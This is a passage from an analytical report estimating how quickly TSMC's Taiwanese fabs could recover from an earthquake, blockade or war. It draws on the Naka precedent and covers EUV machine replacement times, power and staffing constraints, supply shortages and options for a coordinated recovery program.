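| Toolmakers' engineers | Cannot enter during a blockade | Can come after an earthquake | May not legally serve a seized fab |
| Supplies | Cut off until the blockade ends | Usually back within days | Needed at a replacement fab instead |
| Help from the industry | Mostly after the blockade | Enough for one fab, perhaps not for six | Mainly new fabs elsewhere |

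An earthquake that badly damaged one TSMC site would be the closest match to Naka, and in that case the precedent is strong evidence that the same methods would work. A blockade would leave two or three of the conditions unmet for as long as it lasted, and a war could leave all six unmet.

### Buildings and staff

TSMC's buildings have survived several strong earthquakes, and its six largest fabs are spread across Hsinchu, Taichung, Tainan and Kaohsiung. One earthquake or a few missiles would probably leave most of the fabs standing.

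Hsinchu is the most worrying of the four because so much of the industry is there. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome-inspired missile protection* counts six major TSMC fabs in the area and more than 600 technology companies and research bodies. In Kumamoto in 2026, the toolmaker next door had no major damage, but a heavy attack on Hsinchu could hit both the fabs and many of the firms that would normally repair them.

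In a blockade, most engineers would still live near their fabs. In a war, the army might call up some of them, and others would leave with their families. In a Bristol AI Safety Centre study of Taiwan's options in an invasion, Yadav and Reason thought it unlikely that Taiwan or its allies would evacuate key staff by sea, because the organisers would have to work out which engineers were irreplaceable, and those engineers would have to be willing to return.

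They found it more credible that Taiwan would sabotage its own machines as a last resort, to stop China from using them. There is no precedent for this in the earthquakes and fires, because every owner wanted its fab to be as easy to restart as possible. If the staff had removed the masks and a few critical parts, and copies existed abroad, a friendly owner might restart the fab within weeks or months. If they had smashed the optics of the lithography machines, the fab would need new ones.

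An evacuation would at least bring experienced engineers to TSMC's fabs abroad. That could help those fabs expand, but only as fast as they received machines.

### Intact fabs without power

Many of a fab's inputs, such as photoresist, are light enough to fly in, which is an argument for a crash program. Fuel is the problem, since Taiwan imports almost all of its energy.

An airlift of diesel could not keep Taiwan's chip industry running. A fab that draws 100 megawatts uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Diesel generators produce roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so running this fab for one day would take about 600,000 litres, or 500 tonnes, which is about five full loads of a large cargo plane. TSMC's largest sites presumably draw several times as much power.

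Flying in diesel might be enough to keep a few fabs in good condition. If a fab needed only a fifth of its normal power to keep its cleanroom dry and its tools safe, which is a guess, one planeload a day would supply it. Taiwan could also store that fuel in advance. Judging by the Texas fabs, keeping idle fabs powered may be the cheapest way to speed up a later restart. But a government under blockade would also need the fuel for hospitals and the army.

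Once ships could reach Taiwan again, most of the six conditions would return, and past restarts would become a fair guide. Suppose a 3 nm fab took six weeks to restart, the upper end of Faruqui's estimate for a fab idle for seven days. Its wafers would then need about 17 weeks in the fab. Epoch AI's figures imply another 16 weeks between finished dies and shipped AI chips. The total is:

6 weeks + 17 weeks + 16 weeks = 39 weeks

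Even an undamaged fab would ship its first AI chips from new wafers about nine months after restart work began. Extra helpers could shorten only the first six weeks of that period. Surviving wafers would become chips sooner.

After a blockade of several months, the restart could take longer than six weeks. Every fab on the island would also need the same chemicals and specialists at once, which didn't happen in Texas, where only a handful of fabs had stopped.

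### How fabs have changed since 2011

Naka's lines made chips at 40 nm and above, and each wafer took about two months to process. At 2 nm, it typically takes about four months. A 2 nm fab restarting production would therefore need about twice as long to finish its first new wafers and to find out whether a full run of test wafers had worked.

Newer fabs also need more machines for the same number of wafers, because each generation of chips takes more steps to make. TSMC does not seem to publish how many machines its fabs contain. Repair crews dealt with about 1,700 pieces of equipment at the Naka site, and one of TSMC's largest sites surely has several times as many.

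Chipmakers depend heavily on the toolmakers' engineers. According to the *Financial performance* chapter of ASML's 2025 annual report, service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion that year, a quarter of the company's sales and 26% more than in 2024. Some of this was for making machines faster, so the figure overstates ASML's repair work. Yadav and Reason wrote that ASML's machines might not work effectively for even a day without someone overseeing them. This may be too pessimistic, and even if it's right, it doesn't mean that person must come from ASML, since TSMC's staff have run these machines for years.

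Some of ASML's engineers live in Taiwan and would not have to fly in. Colleagues in the Netherlands could advise them remotely as long as the data cables worked. But the engineers could make only limited repairs without spare parts, and foreign companies would probably pull their other staff out of a war zone.

If China seized a fab, the obstacle to restoring production would be political. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that Washington could make TSMC's fabs useless to China by barring American companies from supporting them. The same ban would stop the fabs from supplying anyone else. China might keep some lines running for a while with stored parts and parts taken from other machines, but it probably couldn't keep the most advanced lines running for long.

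### Repairing six giant fabs at once

Naka had up to 2,500 outside helpers a day. At that rate, they would have worked 205,000 person-days in the 82 days before the restart. The true total was lower, perhaps about 80,000, so the calculations below give an upper limit for an effort like Naka's.

TSMC has eleven fabs in Taiwan and five abroad, according to its page *Fab capacity*. It calls the six largest "gigafabs", and each is a group of buildings. Another TSMC page puts their combined capacity at more than 13 million 300 mm wafers a year, which is about three-quarters of the company's total. The average gigafab can therefore process about 180,000 wafers a month, compared with about 25,000 for a fab that TSMC classes as middle-sized.

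If an earthquake or a series of strikes did the same kind of damage to all six, we could scale up from Naka by counting either sites or wafers. For the wafer count, we assume that Naka was about as large as one of those middle-sized fabs.

| Method | Total person-days | People a day for 82 days |
|---|---|---|
| Six sites, each needing what Naka needed | 1.2 million | 15,000 |
| In proportion to wafer capacity | 8.9 million | 108,000 |

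Counting sites gives too low a figure because a gigafab is far bigger than Naka. Counting wafers may give too high a figure because one repaired substation can serve several buildings and crews get faster with practice. But neither method accounts for the extra difficulty of repairing leading-edge machines.

TSMC employs about 84,000 people worldwide, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*, so the larger effort would need more outsiders than the company has staff. Taiwan could find many of them among its electricians, plumbers and builders. Much of the work at Naka was restoring pipes, walls and power lines, which doesn't require years of experience in a fab.

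Specialists would be much scarcer. TweakTown cites a DigiTimes report that TSMC had already sent out nearly all the Taiwanese teams it could spare for its new fabs. In an emergency, though, TSMC could stop building those fabs and send the teams to repair damaged ones. Renesas had no comparable reserve of trained people in 2011.

The crews could repair the fabs one at a time. If the number of workers needed again scales with wafer capacity, about 18,000 people could restore one gigafab in 82 days and then move on to the next, finishing the sixth after 16 months. If they began with the fabs that made the most important chips, customers would suffer much less than if every fab stayed closed for 16 months. Toyota set priorities in a similar way in 2011, but only for one supply chain. TSMC's customers include rivals from several countries, who would each want a different fab repaired first.

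### Replacing the EUV machines

If the EUV machines are beyond repair, the number of helpers hardly matters. The shortest possible replacement time is:

minimum replacement time = machines lost ÷ yearly output available

Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* reports that TSMC had 130 EUV machines in mid-2024, or 56% of the world's total, and now probably has about 200, including machines abroad. The calculations below assume that about 180 of them are in Taiwan.

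ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025. Four were of the newest type, called High NA, which TSMC does not plan to use until 2030, so only the other 44 are relevant. ASML (2026) put its capacity at about 65 standard machines for 2026. It planned to increase that by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was looking into another 30% increase for 2028.

TSMC would not normally get all of them. In *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, LaPedus cites an estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen that TSMC could secure 38 EUV machines in 2027, against demand of about 45.

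| EUV machines lost | All of ASML's 2027 output (85) | TSMC's expected share (38) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 100 | 14 months | 32 months |
| 180 | 25 months | 57 months |

At the 2025 rate of 44 machines a year, replacing 100 would have taken 27 months even if TSMC had received every one.

These are minimum times to deliver the machines. In 2020, AnandTech's *TSMC* reported that an EUV machine took up to six months to install and calibrate. Engineers may be faster now, and they can install one machine while waiting for the next, so installation extends the whole process by up to six months rather than six months per machine. Processing the wafers and packaging the chips then take the usual time.

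The table also overstates the loss, because output would recover gradually. If machines arrived at a steady rate, half of them would be there halfway through the delivery period. Any surviving machines could be kept busier, too. TSMC doubled the number of wafers each EUV machine processed per day between 2019 and mid-2024, but most of that gain is already part of its normal output, so it could not double the number again in an emergency.

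Second-hand machines would be hard to find. TSMC's 56% share implies that other companies had about 100 EUV machines in mid-2024, and those machines were in use. ASML sold only eight used lithography machines of any kind in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 113 new ones, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Buying EUV machines from memory makers could also reduce the supply of memory that AI chips need.

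The same calculation applies to every other type of machine. EUV machines get the attention because only one company makes them, but a lesser-known machine could easily delay a rebuilt fab, as a single polisher seems to have done at Naka in 2021.

### No idle capacity in 2026

After the 2011 earthquake, Renesas found other fabs with room for some of its products. But if an emergency hit Taiwan in 2026 or 2027, almost every advanced fab would already be full.

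TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that customers wanted more chips than TSMC could make (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Chipmaking equipment was also in short supply, which toolmakers blamed on a lack of components from their own suppliers. In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company's planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. Some customers had asked about ordering machines for 2029 and 2030.

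It is less clear whether the shortage will get worse. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reports that TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that on the same results call Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. Both companies also had a motive to talk up demand, since investors were worried about a slowdown in AI. But TSMC was planning to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, which suggests it believed the shortage was real.

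Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's advanced chips. If all of that production stopped and the fabs making the other 10% managed to raise their output by a tenth, the world would have about 11% of its previous supply.

AI companies might still get a large share of the remaining production. The four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced processor dies in 2025, and they could outbid most phone and computer makers. This is probably the best argument for expecting the supply of AI chips to fall less than that of other advanced chips. However, AI's share of the dies has very likely grown since then. By the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, provided 68% of TSMC's revenue, although the category also includes other chips and a share of revenue is not the same as a share of wafers.

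Those dies would also need packaging. TechSpot reports that when TSMC's Arizona fab produced its first wafer for Nvidia's AI chips, the wafer had to go to Taiwan to be made into finished processors. TSMC was still adding advanced packaging capacity in Taiwan in 2025, in Chiayi and Tainan. A disruption in Taiwan could therefore delay AI chips even if their dies came from an undamaged fab in Arizona.

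New fabs abroad will reduce this dependence slowly. TechSpot expects American chipmaking capacity to grow by roughly 50% by 2030, but even then the United States would have only about 10% of world output. That figure includes all kinds of chips, so it understates progress in the most advanced ones, where TSMC is adding most of its American capacity.

### Would emergency money make the difference?

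People who expect a long disruption have been more willing to estimate how long it would last. Scott Huang, a researcher at the bureau that runs the Hsinchu Science Park, warned in late 2025 that if one missile hit a key manufacturing centre there, people would probably be unable to get a new iPhone for three years. Martin and colleagues estimated in 2023 that replacing Taiwan's production would take two to five years.

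Huang's claim seems too strong, because TSMC also makes advanced chips in southern Taiwan and its Arizona fab supplies Apple. Apple could also design a new phone around an older chip. Three years is a more plausible estimate for rebuilding the site the missile hit, especially if it destroyed dozens of EUV machines.

The opposite view, that emergency spending, relaxed rules and pooled engineers would greatly shorten the recovery, is harder to find in print, and nobody prominent seems to have published a detailed plan for it. The nearest statements from 2026 concern ordinary shortages. In June, Wei said the supply chain would "find ways to reach a balance" because companies did not want a third year of pain. In October, Fouquet said ASML was looking for ways to expand by more than the 30% it had already considered for 2028. Both expected companies to respond to strong demand, and demand after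 a disaster would be far stronger.

There would be no shortage of money. According to TechSpot, the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2022 report forecast that a cut-off of Taiwanese chips would reduce American output by 11%. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion a year, that is about $275 billion a month. ASML expects sales of about $50 billion in all of 2026. If the forecast is even roughly right, the United States alone could pay several times the normal price for every machine ASML makes in a year and still come out ahead if that shortened the disruption by a month.

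The disagreement is mostly about how fast the suppliers could respond. In April 2026, heise online's *Lithography systems* reported that ASML could increase production only gradually because it depended on suppliers such as Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. Paying ASML more would not immediately increase the supply of mirrors for its machines.

ASML's recent growth is better evidence for the optimists than that description suggests. It sold 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and had capacity for about 65 in 2026, which is almost 50% more, though this compares sales with capacity. It raised its sales forecast for the year from €36–40 billion in April to €44–45 billion by October. Managers said in July that the planned expansion needed no new cleanrooms, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). ASML did this for ordinary commercial reasons, without anyone treating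 it as a national emergency.

Even if a crash program doubled ASML's 2027 output to 170 machines a year and sent them all to TSMC, replacing 180 machines would take about 13 months, plus the time for installation and the first wafers. No other chipmaker would receive any machines during that time. ASML's suppliers would also need time to double their own output. After a loss on this scale, money could perhaps cut five years to two or three, but not to anything near Naka's 82 days.

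Relaxing rules would save less time than spending money would, because legal requirements cause few of the delays described here. Faster visas would help foreign engineers get to a damaged fab, and faster permits would help with construction elsewhere, but neither would speed up the making of lenses or wafers.

### What a crash program could copy

The most useful lesson from Naka is probably how the repair was organised. Each damaged site in Taiwan would need a crisis centre like Naka's. Somebody above these centres would have to decide which fab got the next spare pump or laser specialist. Renesas never faced that choice because Naka was its only badly damaged fab. TSMC knows its fabs best, so it should probably set the order of repairs on technical grounds. But it would find it hard to decide whether Nvidia or medical equipment makers should wait, and governments would want a say in that.

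Large customers could help restore production, as Toyota did in 2011. Nvidia and Apple have even more to lose from a stoppage at TSMC than carmakers had then. They know less than carmakers about fixing factories, but they could pay the contractors and lend people to find parts.

It is harder to say whether rivals' engineers would help. Memory makers would have much the same motive to help TSMC as Renesas's rivals had in 2011, since the fast memory they sell for AI chips is useless without processor dies to go with it. Samsung would have reasons both to help and to hold back, because it makes this memory but also competes with TSMC for orders. So would Intel, which competes with TSMC but also buys chips from it. TSMC would not want either company's engineers to study its recipes, but it could limit them to helping with power, water, gas lines and common machines.

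Governments could agree in advance on who gets machines first. Renesas managed without such an agreement after the 2021 fire, but it needed only about twenty machines. Replacing a hundred EUV machines would take more than a year of deliveries away from other chipmakers, who would surely object unless someone had already promised to compensate them. It would make sense to send the first machines to fabs that needed only a few to restart.

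Qualification may be easier to speed up for AI chips than it was for car chips. A faulty chip in a braking system can kill somebody, whereas one in a data centre can ruin a calculation or stop a server, and the operator can test for faults and swap out the board. AI companies could therefore accept chips from a restarted line after fewer tests, and use them first for work that they can easily repeat. They should agree with TSMC before an emergency on which tests matter, because skipping tests at random could fill a data centre with chips that fail after three months.

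Second sources need more preparation than any other part of the program. TSMC has an advantage over Renesas here because it can use its own recipes in its own fabs abroad. According to TechSpot, it has committed to three plants in Arizona and agreed to add four more by 2028. For AI chips, each of these fabs should have enough advanced packaging nearby to finish what it makes, or TSMC will have nowhere to package the wafers when Taiwan is cut off. Customers would also need to get their chips approved at the second fab while the first was still running.

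TSMC might also be able to use another company's factory. In October 2026 Wei said TSMC was discussing cooperation with TeraFab, a chipmaking project started by Tesla and SpaceX, on the condition that TSMC ran the factory. If TSMC can learn to transfer its recipes to a building it did not design, it may be able to recover faster after losing one of its own. But an unfinished factory would not help in the first year, and this one would compete with every other factory for the same machines.

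### Repairs under fire

In every past recovery, the worst of the danger was over when repairs began, although Naka still had aftershocks. In a war over Taiwan, an enemy could wait until the new machines arrived and then destroy them too.

The risk of further attacks would change which repairs made sense. Few companies would send scarce EUV machines, or the people who install them, to a site within range of attack, and insurers would be unlikely to cover either. During a long war, crews in Taiwan might do better to protect the surviving machines from damp and further damage than to try to restart the lines. If they could get some machines out, TSMC could use them abroad, but moving a lithography machine off a besieged island would be difficult, and nobody has tried it.

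New machines would then go to Arizona, Japan or Korea, even if a repaired fab in Taiwan could have used them sooner. Builders abroad could work in safety, but they would have to start from an earlier stage, without most of the staff and suppliers that TSMC has in Taiwan. A ceasefire might not reverse this, since a company deciding where to install a $200 million machine would have to consider whether the ceasefire would last.
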